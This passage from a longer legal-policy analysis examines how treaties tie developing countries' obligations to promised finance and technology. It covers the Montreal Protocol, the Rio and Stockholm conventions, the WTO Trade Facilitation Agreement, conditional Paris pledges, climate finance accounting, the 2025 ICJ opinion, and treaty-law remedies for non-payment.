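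But funding has not guaranteed compliance. In 2016 the parties agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Of 122 developing countries with usable data, 14 recently reported consumption above their baselines, and eight of those 14 already had approved plans. The HFC limits are also loose. Under 61 of the first 73 approved plans, a country could use more HFCs in 2029 than its 2020–2022 average. When limits are that loose, compliance is weak evidence of the effect of money or of any clause.

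Trade restrictions gave countries a separate reason to join. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, that they would stop importing from non-members. A state that had not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counted as a non-member for that chemical. A small country without a CFC factory would have found it hard to stay out, because it could no longer buy CFCs from members to service its refrigerators.

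The 1987 text already restricted trade with non-members, but India and China had still not joined by 1990. Both could make CFCs at home and sell them in huge domestic markets. This suggests that trade restrictions alone were not enough for the countries that mattered most. The evidence is not conclusive, because the import ban was only months old and the parties did not agree on an export ban for every member until the London meeting. Once a country had joined, the bans mainly discouraged it from leaving. After four years under the first limits, India could have withdrawn on a year's notice, but members would then have had to apply the bans to it. A country that used paragraph 6 would keep its membership and its trade, and could still receive money from the Fund.

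The effect of cheap substitutes is easier to isolate by comparing CFCs with methyl bromide, which lacked them. Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in soil and stored crops. No single substitute worked for all its uses, and an alternative that suited one farm could fail on a neighboring farm with different soil. Developing countries had the same Fund, the same clause and similar trade rules as for CFCs, but they resisted a phase-out date for years. The parties eventually gave them until 2015, ten years longer than rich countries, with $25 million a year for work on alternatives. Some delegates said that food supplies came first. Promises of help evidently did less to secure agreement when nobody yet knew what technology to transfer.

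This evidence suggests that the clause did little to cause the cuts themselves. It probably did more to bring India into the treaty. According to Rajan, only two significant issues stood in the way of India's membership after the Geneva meeting of May 1990: American opposition to the fund, and guarantees of technology transfer. The United States dropped its opposition before the London meeting opened. Rich countries never guaranteed technology transfer, and India's delegation got the wording of Articles 5 and 10A instead. India and China both joined, and the limits began to bind them years before anyone could know whether the clause would protect a country that relied on it.

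## Finance and technology conditions in other treaties

The wording that India accepted in London soon appeared in other treaties. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments began signing conventions on climate change and biological diversity. Article 4(7) of the climate convention and Article 20(4) of the biodiversity convention are almost identical. In both, the extent to which developing countries "will effectively implement" their commitments "will depend on" how well developed countries carry out theirs on finance and technology. Negotiators used the formula again in 2001, in Article 13(4) of the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, chemicals such as DDT that last for years and build up in the bodies of people and animals. None of the three conventions includes the Montreal Protocol's procedure for pausing enforcement.

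The two Rio clauses also provide that implementation will take fully into account that economic development and the eradication of poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". This is an allowance for poverty, not a conditional obligation. The Stockholm clause puts this allowance in a separate sentence and balances it against the need to protect human health and the environment. It also adds technical assistance to what developed countries have to deliver.

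### What "will depend on" means in law

Countries that joined the climate convention have to report on their emissions and policies, and developed countries have to cover the "agreed full costs" of developing countries' reports. Yu (2009), in *The Gap Between Commitments and Implementation*, found that the Global Environment Facility, the fund that pays for the reports, gave each country at most $420,000, whether or not that met the full cost. If Bolivia's report cost $600,000, for example, the fund would leave at least $180,000 uncovered.

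Developing countries have tended to read the clause as a condition, so that Bolivia owes only as much of the report as the money covers, about 70%. Developed countries have tended to read it as a statement of fact that governments that get less help will do less, which leaves Bolivia still owing the whole report. A middle reading treats the clause as a guide to interpreting the convention's vaguer duties. Bolivia would then owe a report, but other members should accept a less detailed or later one than they would expect from Germany.

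The condition reading has some support. Negotiators put the clause among the binding commitments rather than in the preamble, and lawyers presume that a binding provision has some effect. "Extent" also suggests an amount that can vary. But the drafters generally used "shall" for duties and chose "will" here, and they wrote about what developing countries will effectively implement, not what they owe. They had also seen developed countries reject a clear condition in London two years earlier and accept "will depend upon" instead. *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019), a handbook for negotiators from developing countries, describes the convention as recognizing this dependence, which is closer to the factual reading.

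The middle reading seems best for the climate convention. Developing countries have general duties under it, such as drawing up programs to limit emissions, and may take their own priorities into account. Depledge thinks this gives them considerable latitude. With that much latitude, they have little need for a condition that would loosen their duties further. When governments negotiated binding emission targets for the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, they agreed from the start that developing countries would take on no new commitments.

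The biodiversity clause has even fewer firm duties to make conditional, because most of that convention's conservation duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate". A condition would also require someone to decide that developed countries had failed to meet their obligations. Britain declared when it joined that the members' conference could decide how much money the financial mechanism needed, but not how much any member had to contribute. On that reading, the conference would find it hard to declare a country in default.

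The Stockholm clause could matter more because the duties are firmer. Members must stop making and using certain chemicals, and they set 2025 as the date for ending the use of PCBs, the insulating oils in many old transformers. Suppose a developing country still has thousands of these transformers because no donor paid to replace them. It has violated the convention if the clause is a statement of fact, but not if the clause is a condition. Under the middle reading it probably has too, but other members should respond with help. Members agreed on a compliance procedure only in 2023 and designed it more to assist countries than to punish them, so the middle reading fits their practice best here too.

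Even if all three clauses were conditions, nobody could say with much confidence how far they had released developing countries from their obligations. Yu, writing for the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, concluded that climate finance was far too low. But he could not determine exactly whether developed countries had met their duty to pay incremental costs, because they reported in different currencies and for different years. Nearly all the money they counted was also part of their ordinary aid budgets, although the convention promised "new and additional" funds. The United States reported $277 billion of bilateral finance for cutting emissions in 2001–2004, up from $2.4 billion in 1997–2000. The $277 billion included export credits, loan guarantees and some private investment. Under a proportional clause, counting these alone could have eliminated the shortfall on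 paper. Stilwell (2011), in *Operationalizing the UNFCCC Finance Mechanism*, saw the Montreal Protocol's list of eligible costs as a more precise model.

Later environmental negotiators have not strengthened the formula. Under the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury, the effectiveness of developing countries' implementation "will be related to" the finance provisions, which is weaker than "depend on". In the talks on a plastics treaty, developing countries made finance one of their main demands. Many wanted a new fund, while developed countries mostly preferred to use existing ones. The August 2025 session in Geneva ended without a treaty after delegates failed to agree on either of the chair's two drafts.

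### A trade agreement that waits for capacity

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote a much more exact clause into the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017 and is meant to get goods across borders faster. For example, members should set up a single window, one place where a trader submits all the documents that border agencies need. Such duties require members to build or reform something rather than give something up, and many of them take software, equipment and trained staff.

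Each developing member decides which of three categories each provision belongs in. Category A provisions apply from the start, or within a year for the poorest members. Category B provisions apply from a later date that the member chooses. The member implements Category C provisions only after a transition period and with outside help. For each of these, it tells the other members what help it needs and sets a date. Donors "agree to facilitate" assistance on mutually agreed terms, so any donor can turn down a particular project.

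Suppose Bolivia has put the single window in Category C with a date of December 31, 2027, and no donor has offered support. Bolivia can ask for more time until early September, 120 days before the deadline. It must give its reasons and a new date, but it needs no one's approval for an extension of up to 18 months, as the WTO's *Extension of implementation dates* (2026) explains. The new deadline could therefore be as late as the end of June 2029. A country on the United Nations list of least developed countries could take up to three years. Anything longer, or a second extension, needs the agreement of the Committee on Trade Facilitation, on which all members sit.

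If the committee refuses and Bolivia still cannot build the single window, it can notify the committee that it lacks the capacity. The committee then has 60 days to set up a group of five independent experts, balanced between developed and developing countries. The group examines Bolivia's self-assessment and makes a recommendation within 120 days of being formed. No other member can start a WTO dispute against Bolivia over the single window until the committee's first meeting after the recommendation. The committee meets several times a year, so this protection would probably last most of a year. A least developed country could keep it for up to two years longer.

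The main rule, in Article 13, is that where a developing member still lacks the capacity to implement a provision, implementation "will not be required until implementation capacity has been acquired". This is a true condition, because a member without the capacity does not yet owe the reform. But the procedure is incomplete. If the experts thought Bolivia could comply and the committee could not agree on what to do, another member could bring a dispute, and a WTO panel might have to decide what capacity means.

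Probably no WTO member has yet given notice that it lacks capacity. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (June 2026) covers extensions, donor arrangements and early implementation but includes no such notice. Governments seem to find it easier to ask for more time than to say they lack capacity.

Bolivia would never have to show that a donor had broken a promise. Under the negotiating mandate that members agreed in 2004, a country would be excused from reforms that need infrastructure if the necessary support had not come and it still lacked the capacity. Article 13 keeps only the capacity test. This avoids the argument over "new and additional" money, but it also means that Bolivia would probably get no relief from a donor's broken promise if it could afford the single window itself.

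WTO members had good reason to be this exact, because a member that wins a WTO dispute can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. A poor country that relied on the words "will depend on" would have risked tariffs on its exports if a panel interpreted them differently. No one can impose such a penalty under the climate convention, so vague wording is much less risky for a developing country there. Exact wording was also easier because the agreement consists of small, separate reforms. A government can more easily say which border procedure it can't yet carry out than which part of "protecting the climate" it lacks the money for.

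### How much members have implemented

The committee finished its second review of the agreement on December 4, 2026. Members have notified 89.6% of all commitments as implemented, up from 71.6% at the end of 2021, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026). Among the least developed countries, the rate rose from 34.2% to 72.3%. These figures combine all three categories, including the Category A provisions that countries chose because they were easy.

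By June, 97 members had put 1,144 provisions in Category C, about 12 each. WTO divides them by the help that members have reported:

| Status of Category C provisions, June 2026 | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement with a donor | 298 | 26.0% |
| Implemented with the member's own resources | 33 | 2.9% |
| No arrangement with a donor | 153 | 13.4% |
| Not known | 660 | 57.7% |

The large unknown share makes these figures hard to use. The Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility (TFAF), a WTO fund that helps countries find donors, got clearer answers by surveying the 97 members directly. TFAF's *Mobilization of Assistance and Capacity Building* (2025) reports that the 54 members who replied had 688 provisions in Category C. More than half, 354, still needed an arrangement for help, while 99 were part of a current one. Only 50, or 7%, were confirmed as implemented. The true number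 implemented may well be higher, because members had stopped looking for help with the other 185 for unknown reasons and may have completed some of those without reporting it.

Official rates probably overstate progress because they rely on governments' own reports. The United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, compared them with more detailed assessments in 26 developing countries. In 77% of cases, the country had done less than it had notified, according to UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026). An overall rate near 90% is therefore weak evidence that the Category C system has delivered working reforms.

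### The cost in delay

The Trade Facilitation Agreement sets no final date for full implementation by all members. Nearly ten years after it took effect, about a third of Category C provisions fall due between 2026 and 2030, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). Samoa's implementation dates run as late as December 2040 (WTO, 2026).

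Members have also postponed many implementation dates. *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Freight News, 2026) reports that members had made 364 requests for extensions by February 2026, three-quarters of them for Category C provisions. That is about 273 requests, compared with 1,144 Category C provisions. Some members have asked more than once, so the share of provisions affected is probably below a quarter. Members have made the most requests for the single window, followed by cooperation between border agencies.

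Such delays can be expensive for traders. One integrated border operation cut crossing times from 72 hours to 30 minutes, according to the submissions to the WTO review. If a government postpones a similar reform by three years, trucks may lose almost three days at each crossing until then, including trucks from a landlocked neighbor that had no say in the decision.

The procedure is also hardest on the weakest administrations, because a government that struggles to coordinate its border agencies may also struggle to file a notice 120 days in advance. Of the 364 requests, 94 came after the deadline, and the committee had not approved 66 of those 94 by June.

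It is harder to tell how much of the delay comes from the clause and how much from missing help. By December, 13 members had implemented 41 Category C provisions with their own resources. Members have also completed 79 Category C provisions ahead of schedule. They may have wanted the reforms anyway and given up on donors, or some of these provisions may never have belonged in Category C. Nobody reviews a member's choice of category at the start. TFAF also found countries asking for laboratories and electronic systems that the relevant rules do not necessarily require. But the 48 surveyed countries still looking for help can hardly all be stalling, since nine in ten of those surveyed had approached donors. Several said that donors offered ready-made projects or paid for only one of the steps a reform needed.

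The clause has not secured steady funding. UNCTAD reports that support for trade facilitation has declined over the past five years. TFAF gives grants to countries that have found no other donor, but its trust fund has received no new contributions for four years. The fund had about 819,000 Swiss francs left at the end of 2025 after setting aside money for approved grants. TFAF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) warns that the fund can't pay for further grants and that more countries may ask for extensions. WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that several groups of developing countries told the committee in October 2026 that they were worried about the fund's future. In the December review, members agreed to collect more data on unmet needs and to discuss them every year. Donors lose little by leaving the fund short, because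 a late single window in Bolivia mostly hurts Bolivia and its nearby trading partners. The United States and China would lose much more if Brazil restarted its data centers.

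## Conditional climate pledges and the finance shortfall

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own nationally determined contribution (NDC), a plan for limiting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and submits a new one every five years. Many developing countries divide their plans in two. They offer to carry out the unconditional part with their own resources, and the conditional part only if other countries provide money, technology or training. Article 4(7) of the climate convention left unclear how far developing countries' efforts depended on finance, but each government can specify this in its NDC.

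A country has no duty to achieve its NDC, so the conditional part is closer to an offer to act in return for support than to a conditional obligation. But well over a hundred governments have made such offers, and none needed donors to agree to the wording.

### What Bangladesh offers

Bangladesh submitted its current pledge in September 2025. The government forecast that without new measures the country's emissions would rise from about 252 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2022 to 418 million in 2035. This unit converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The government offered two sets of cuts below that forecast.

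| Part of the pledge | Cut in 2035, million tons | Share of forecast | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 27 | 6.4% | $26 billion |
| Conditional on support | 58 | 13.9% | $90 billion |
| Total | 85 | 20.3% | $116 billion |

Bangladesh would emit about 391 million tons in 2035 if it paid for emission cuts with only its own money. With full international support it would emit 333 million, which is still a third more than in 2022. The conditional cuts cost about 60% more per ton than the unconditional ones, probably because the government put the cheaper measures in its unconditional pledge.

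No formula ties the size of Bangladesh's conditional cuts to the share of the $90 billion that donors provide. Under a proportional clause, if donors provided $45 billion, Bangladesh would have to make half of the conditional cuts, or 29 million tons, on top of its unconditional 27 million. Without one, it would presumably carry out whichever projects donors funded, and those might save much more or much less than 29 million tons. The $90 billion figure is also Bangladesh's own estimate, which no donor has accepted.

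Another weakness is that the government making the pledge also forecasts the baseline. If slow economic growth would have kept emissions to only 390 million tons anyway, Bangladesh could do nothing and still report that it had met the unconditional part in full. Donors who paid for the conditional part would also find it hard to tell how much their money had reduced emissions.

### How precisely countries state their conditions

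Bangladesh's pledge is unusually clear, but conditional pledges are common. Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2020) analyzed the 168 pledges that countries had submitted by June 2019 in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*. Of these, 136 (81%) depended on at least one kind of support, according to Climate Policy's summary of the same research, *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (2019). That share is high given that the total includes rich countries, which have no one to ask for support.

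Governments often defined these conditions poorly. Many asked for support without giving an amount, or gave a total without separating what they would pay themselves. Pauw and colleagues also found that the conditional parts of the pledges would together cost more than all the climate finance developed countries had promised. Some conditions would therefore go unmet even if donors kept their promises and all the money went to these pledges.

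In 2022 India pledged that half of its electricity-generating capacity would not depend on fossil fuels by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and low-cost international finance. It did not specify how much help, or at what interest rate. In July 2025 the government announced that it had reached 50%, five years early. Foreign lenders had financed some of the new plants, but the condition was too vague for anyone to tell whether it had been met. Falling prices probably helped more than any donor did. Since the Paris Agreement, the world has adopted solar power seven times faster than forecasters expected, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026).

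*Conditions and risks attached* (Devpolicy, 2019) argues that conditional pledges could make the agreement fairer if they led to more support for countries that have contributed little to global emissions, but could become a critical weakness if developed countries lacked the political will to provide it. Both effects depend on donors treating the conditions as requests for payment, which donors can hardly meet when no amount is stated.

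Countries have since become better at stating the amount. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), from the secretariat of the climate convention, covers the first 64 pledges of the latest round. Two-thirds of them had conditional elements. Most gave some information about costs, and about half put a figure on their total needs. The figures add up to about $1.97 trillion, divided as follows:

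| Expected source of the money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| International | $1.07 trillion | 54% |
| Domestic | $214 billion | 11% |
| Not specified | $682 billion | 35% |

For a third of the money they said they needed, then, governments had not specified whether they or somebody else would pay. The drop from 81% to two-thirds is weak evidence that conditions are becoming rarer, because the 64 were early submitters and may include a larger share of rich countries. The number of parties with new pledges has since risen to 167, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference.

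### What the conditional parts would save

In its annual estimate of the effect of countries' climate pledges, the United Nations Environment Programme projected warming this century of up to 2.8°C under existing policies, up to 2.5°C if countries carried out only their unconditional pledges, and up to 2.3°C if they also carried out the conditional ones (UNEP, 2025). The conditional pledges would therefore lower projected warming by about 0.2°C, compared with about 0.3°C for the unconditional ones.

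The conditional parts would lower global emissions in 2030 by about two billion tons, the Mail & Guardian reported from the same assessment. The unconditional pledges alone would leave emissions 12 billion tons above a path to 2°C and 20 billion above a path to 1.5°C. If donors had paid in full, that would therefore have closed about a sixth of the first gap and a tenth of the second.

The October 2026 edition raises UNEP's projection to 2.6°C even if governments fully implement their pledges, partly because the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement and researchers have revised their estimates of past emissions, Renewable Matter reports. According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emissions in 2035 would still be six billion tons above a path that stays below 2°C, even with the conditional pledges included. They would be 16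 billion tons above the best remaining path to 1.5°C, which overshoots that level and returns to it by 2100.

According to the same summary, the new pledges would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. The lower figure probably covers only the unconditional parts and the higher one all parts. If so, the conditional parts account for four percentage points, or about 2.3 billion of the 58.4 billion tons the world emitted in 2025. *The new NDCs for 2035*, from PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, projects a similar difference, with cuts of 8–9% below 2019 levels without the conditional parts and 11–12% with them.

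Losing two billion tons of emissions cuts a year is serious for the climate, but those cuts are spread over more than a hundred countries. Bangladesh's conditional cut of 58 million tons is a tenth of a percent of global emissions. A donor that refuses to pay for it will see no noticeable change in its own weather, so the condition puts almost no pressure on any single donor.

### The $100 billion goal and its successor

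In 2009 developed countries set a goal of jointly mobilizing $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, and later extended it to 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, recorded about $83 billion for 2020 and $90 billion for 2021. Finance first passed the goal in 2022, two years late, reaching $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). It rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026).

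Public money fell by 2.6% in 2024, to $101.6 billion, according to eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024*. Total climate finance still grew because private investment that public money had helped to attract rose by a third, to $30.5 billion. Private investors look for projects that earn a return, so they are more likely to finance a solar farm than a sea wall. Adaptation, which includes sea walls, received a quarter of the total in 2024, down from a third in 2020. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion, or 7% of the total, which was less than they had received two years earlier, the OECD found.

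At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, developed countries agreed to a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries called it insufficient, and they have some support in the decision that set the goal, where governments noted that developing countries had put the cost of their pledges at $455 billion to $584 billion a year until 2030. The new goal would cover 51% to 66% of that annual cost, but its deadline is five years after the period the estimates cover. However, not all of the money has to come from abroad, and governments asking for money have a reason to give high estimates.

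Finance would have to grow by more than 7% a year to rise from $136.7 billion in 2024 to $300 billion in 2035. It grew by 3% in 2024. Donors will get some help from a rule change that lets them count all the climate lending of multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank. For the old goal, the OECD counted only the share it attributed to developed countries.

The world spends far more than this on climate measures. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) gives a United Nations average of $1.9 trillion a year for 2023 and 2024, counting public and private money in all countries. Developed countries provided and mobilized about 7% of that total for developing ones.

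### Loans and relabeled aid

Most public climate finance consists of loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, and the OECD counts a loan at its full face value. Critics argue that only the gift contained in a loan should count. Consider a loan of $100 million to Bangladesh at 2% interest, with the principal due after ten years, when a commercial bank would have charged 7%. At the commercial rate, Bangladesh's repayments are worth $65 million today:

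2 × (1/1.07 + 1/1.07² + ... + 1/1.07¹⁰) + 100/1.07¹⁰ ≈ 14 + 51 = 65

The lender has in effect given Bangladesh $35 million. The OECD would count $100 million, even if the lender had charged the full 7% and given nothing.

The charity Oxfam adjusts for this and for projects with only a slight connection to the climate. It put the true value of finance in 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion, less than a third of the OECD's figure.

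Donors can answer that they promised to "mobilize" money from a wide variety of public and private sources, and a loan at any interest rate fits that wording. Such loans can also be useful. A wind farm can repay its loan by selling electricity, and a government that could not borrow from commercial banks can benefit from a loan at 7%. This defense is much weaker for adaptation. A sea wall earns no income, so taxpayers in the threatened country have to repay the loan.

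The dispute over relabeled aid is about whether the money would have been given as aid anyway. If a donor labels $3 billion of an unchanged $10 billion aid budget as climate finance, it can report that $3 billion even though developing countries receive nothing extra. According to Hijauku's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024*, campaigners say that this is happening while several rich countries cut their aid budgets. Both the campaigners and the governments that report the figures are interested parties. The dispute is hard to resolve because the climate convention set no baseline for the "new and additional" money it promised, and nobody knows how much aid a country would have given if climate change were not a concern.

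The official total can also understate the help that developing countries receive. The OECD notes that its figures cover only what developed countries provide and mobilize. They exclude Chinese lending, for example.

These accounting choices would determine how much a country owed under any clause that tied its emissions cuts to the money delivered. For example, a clause could make Bangladesh's conditional cut of 58 million tons proportional to the share of the $100 billion goal that donors delivered. By the OECD's count for 2022, donors had met the goal in full, so Bangladesh would owe all 58 million tons. By Oxfam's count, they had delivered 28% to 35% of it, so Bangladesh would owe 16 to 20 million. The parties would have to agree on the accounting before they agreed on the clause, since afterwards each side would know which method favored it.

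### When the money does not come

When developed countries missed the 2020 deadline, the closest anyone came to a finding of failure was a sentence in the 2021 Glasgow conference decision, in which governments noted the fact "with deep regret". They named no country, and could hardly have singled one out, because the goal was joint and developed countries had never divided it into national shares. Germany could say that it had done its part and that others had not. Donors to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had no such defense, because each had an assessed contribution and the fund's treasurer recorded how much of it they had paid.

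The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take up the case of a developed country that fails to submit its required report on the finance it plans to provide, but it cannot act on its own against a country that reports its plans and then doesn't pay. The committee also cannot judge whether Bangladesh's conditions have been met. Bangladesh does not need it to, because the government can leave the conditional part of its pledge undone and no other country can accuse it of a violation.

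The OECD told AFP that the data for 2025, the last year of the $100 billion goal, would not be available before 2027. A country that wanted to respond to a shortfall in that year would therefore have to wait at least a year for formal confirmation that there had been one.

Ecuador once made a conditional offer whose terms were precise enough to make its failure clear. In 2007 it proposed to leave a large oil field under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, untouched if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. By August 2013 it had received about $13 million, less than half a percent. President Rafael Correa canceled the plan, said that the world had failed Ecuador, and let drilling begin three years later. No treaty had obliged other countries to pay or Ecuador to hold off drilling. Critics suspected that the government had wanted the oil all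 along, but they could not prove it because so little of the money had been paid. Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop the drilling.

Ecuador could at least make its threat visible. Most conditional pledges concern things a country would build, such as railways or power lines, and few people notice when a railway isn't built. The failure may also have several causes, so if the railway hasn't been built by 2035, the government can blame the donors and the donors can blame the government's planning ministry.

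A country that provides finance can also leave the treaty. When the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, it was freed from the agreement's duty to provide finance, and developing countries' pledges have no mechanism that responds to a withdrawal. Those countries can revise their pledges, but under the agreement each new pledge should go further than the last.

### The International Court of Justice on finance

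Rich and developing countries had long disagreed about whether the promise of climate finance was legally binding. On July 23, 2025, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, addressed the question in a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and other courts give them considerable weight.

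The Court concluded that developed countries that are parties to the Paris Agreement have a binding duty to provide finance. The agreement sets no amount, but in the Court's view they must provide finance in a manner and at a level that allows the world to reach the agreement's goals. Factors for judging that level include what developed countries can afford and what developing countries need. The Court also held that parties must perform in good faith their duties to cooperate, including through transfers of money and technology.

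This makes it harder for a donor to argue that climate finance is charity. A government could no longer safely assume that a token sum would meet its duty. But the Court did not calculate how much anyone owed, and it did not decide whether any particular country had broken its duty, because the General Assembly had asked a general question. A case against a single donor would remain difficult to prove because the $300 billion goal is still a joint one.

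The Court held that every party must use its best efforts to cut emissions, and that a country's level of development and national circumstances affect how much others can demand of it. It did not rule that developing countries may do less when the money falls short. Bangladesh could rely on the Court's standard if it lacked the $90 billion for its conditional cuts, even if every donor had paid its fair share. The standard would be much less help to a richer developing country that could afford its conditional cuts but withheld them only because donors had not paid.

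## What the law of treaties allows when there is no clause

If a treaty has no clause covering what happens when promised help doesn't arrive, a country has to rely on the general rules of treaty law. Most of these are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. Under Article 42, a state may suspend or leave a treaty only as the treaty itself or the convention allows, so a government cannot do either just because it has come to think the terms unfair.

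Unpaid contributions to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund are a good test of these rules. Suppose the protocol lacked the paragraphs India won in London, the United States stopped contributing, and India wanted to stop cutting ozone-depleting chemicals until payments resumed. Duval found two arguments in the Vienna Convention that developing countries could use. A donor that does not pay may have committed a material breach, and the loss of the money may be a fundamental change of circumstances.

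### Article 60

Article 60 applies only to material breaches. A state commits one if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Because the definition depends on the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation, a fairly small default on an essential promise might qualify, while years of late paperwork would not.

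Duval argues that failing to pay contributions to the Montreal Protocol's fund is a material breach. Developing countries could not comply without the money, and several refused to join until there was a fund. This shows that the money was essential to those countries, but the test is whether it is essential to the protocol's purpose, which is to protect the ozone layer. CFC use in developing countries could have grown enough to defeat that purpose, so Duval is probably right about a large donor that stops paying altogether. The case is weaker against a donor that pays late, and it fails if contributions are voluntary, as the United States has maintained.

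If a treaty has only two parties, the victim of a material breach may suspend or terminate it. For treaties with more members, Article 60 has three rules:

| Who may act | Condition | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties together | They agree unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either with the defaulting state or for everyone |
| A specially affected party | The breach affects it more than others | Suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state |
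| Any party except the defaulting state | The breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend its own duties toward all members |

India would be very unlikely to get unanimous agreement, because it would need the consent of 196 other parties, including donors that would have to explain to their voters why India could keep using the chemicals.

India would also struggle to show that the breach specially affected it. Donors pay into a common fund, so missing American payments would hurt well over a hundred developing countries. India's case would be stronger if the United States had promised to pay for a particular Indian project. Even then, as Duval finds, India could suspend the protocol only in its relations with the United States and would still owe its duties to everyone else. The right would be nearly useless, because any CFCs India released would harm the other parties too.

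Duval thought that India could suspend its duties toward the other members only if they all agreed. She did not consider the rule on radical change, which requires no one's agreement. Its drafters were thinking of treaties such as disarmament agreements, where one member's secret weapons program can make restraint dangerous for all the others. Missing contributions would probably not meet the test, because Germany's duties, and the cost of performing them, would be the same whether or not the United States paid. That might change if the United States went back to making CFCs on a large scale, because everyone else's restraint would then achieve much less.

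Article 60 also has an exception for provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. If one government mistreats prisoners of war, its enemy still may not mistreat the prisoners it holds, because they would suffer for a breach they did not commit.

### Giving notice

Articles 65 to 68 set out what a state must do before it suspends a treaty. India would have to notify the other parties in writing of what it proposed to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objected, India could suspend the treaty by sending the other parties a formal document. It could revoke either the notice or the document before it took effect.

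If the United States objected, the two countries would have to seek a settlement by peaceful means, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. After 12 months without one, either could request conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and proposes a solution. If India gave notice on January 1, 2028, and the United States objected on March 1, conciliation could begin in March 2029. The commission has a year to report once its members are in place, so its report might not arrive until well into 2030, and neither side would have to accept it. The convention is unclear on whether India could stop performing in the meantime.

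India might not even get conciliation, because neither it nor the United States has joined the Vienna Convention. It would have to rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* (2011) notes that the International Court of Justice considered Article 60 to be existing custom "in many respects" as early as 1971. Conciliation, however, requires a state's agreement.

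Some duty to give fair notice probably exists under customary international law. In May 1992 Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending a treaty on building dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river but did not do so until October. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty. A restrained party that sees a provider is going to default may therefore have to keep performing until the default occurs.

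### Withholding performance

An older principle, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus* (the defense of an unperformed contract), has far fewer formalities. When two parties owe each other performance, either may withhold its own for as long as the other does. If two countries agree to exchange prisoners on a bridge and one arrives with none, the other can leave with the prisoners it brought without giving three months' notice.

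The idea has roots in Roman law and early English contract law. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist, applied it to treaties in 1625, reasoning that every clause "has the binding force of a condition". In contract law, however, a party that agreed to perform first usually cannot use the defense to avoid doing so. Restrained parties often agree to perform first, and they could then withhold only what they still owed after the provider's deadline had passed.

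International courts have mostly avoided deciding whether the principle applies to states. In 1937 Belgium argued that the Netherlands had lost the right to rely on a treaty about the waters of the Meuse because it had broken the treaty itself. The court found no Dutch violation, so it did not rule on the argument. Two of its judges wrote separately in favor of the principle.

A better opportunity came in a dispute between Greece and the country now called North Macedonia. Greece objected to its neighbor's name, which is also the name of a Greek region. In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to oppose its neighbor's membership in international organizations as long as it joined under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At a summit in April 2008, Greece nevertheless opposed its neighbor's admission to NATO because the name dispute was unresolved. NATO did not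 invite the country to join.

Greece told the International Court of Justice that it had kept its promise. Greece also offered three defenses in case the Court disagreed: withholding performance, suspension under Article 60, and countermeasures. All three depended on alleged violations by its neighbor, including hostile schoolbooks, billboards with an altered Greek flag, a renamed airport, and bad faith in the talks over that country's name. Greece argued that a state could withhold performance without giving notice or proving the violation beforehand.

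The International Court of Justice's *5 December 2011 Judgment* (2011) found by 15 votes to one that Greece had broken the agreement. The Court accepted only one of Greece's complaints against the other party, that an army regiment had used a banned symbol in 2004. The regiment stopped using it that year after Greece protested. This was not a material breach, and Greece could not show that its objection four years later was a response to it. All of Greece's further defenses therefore failed on the facts, and the Court did not decide whether a right to withhold performance still exists.

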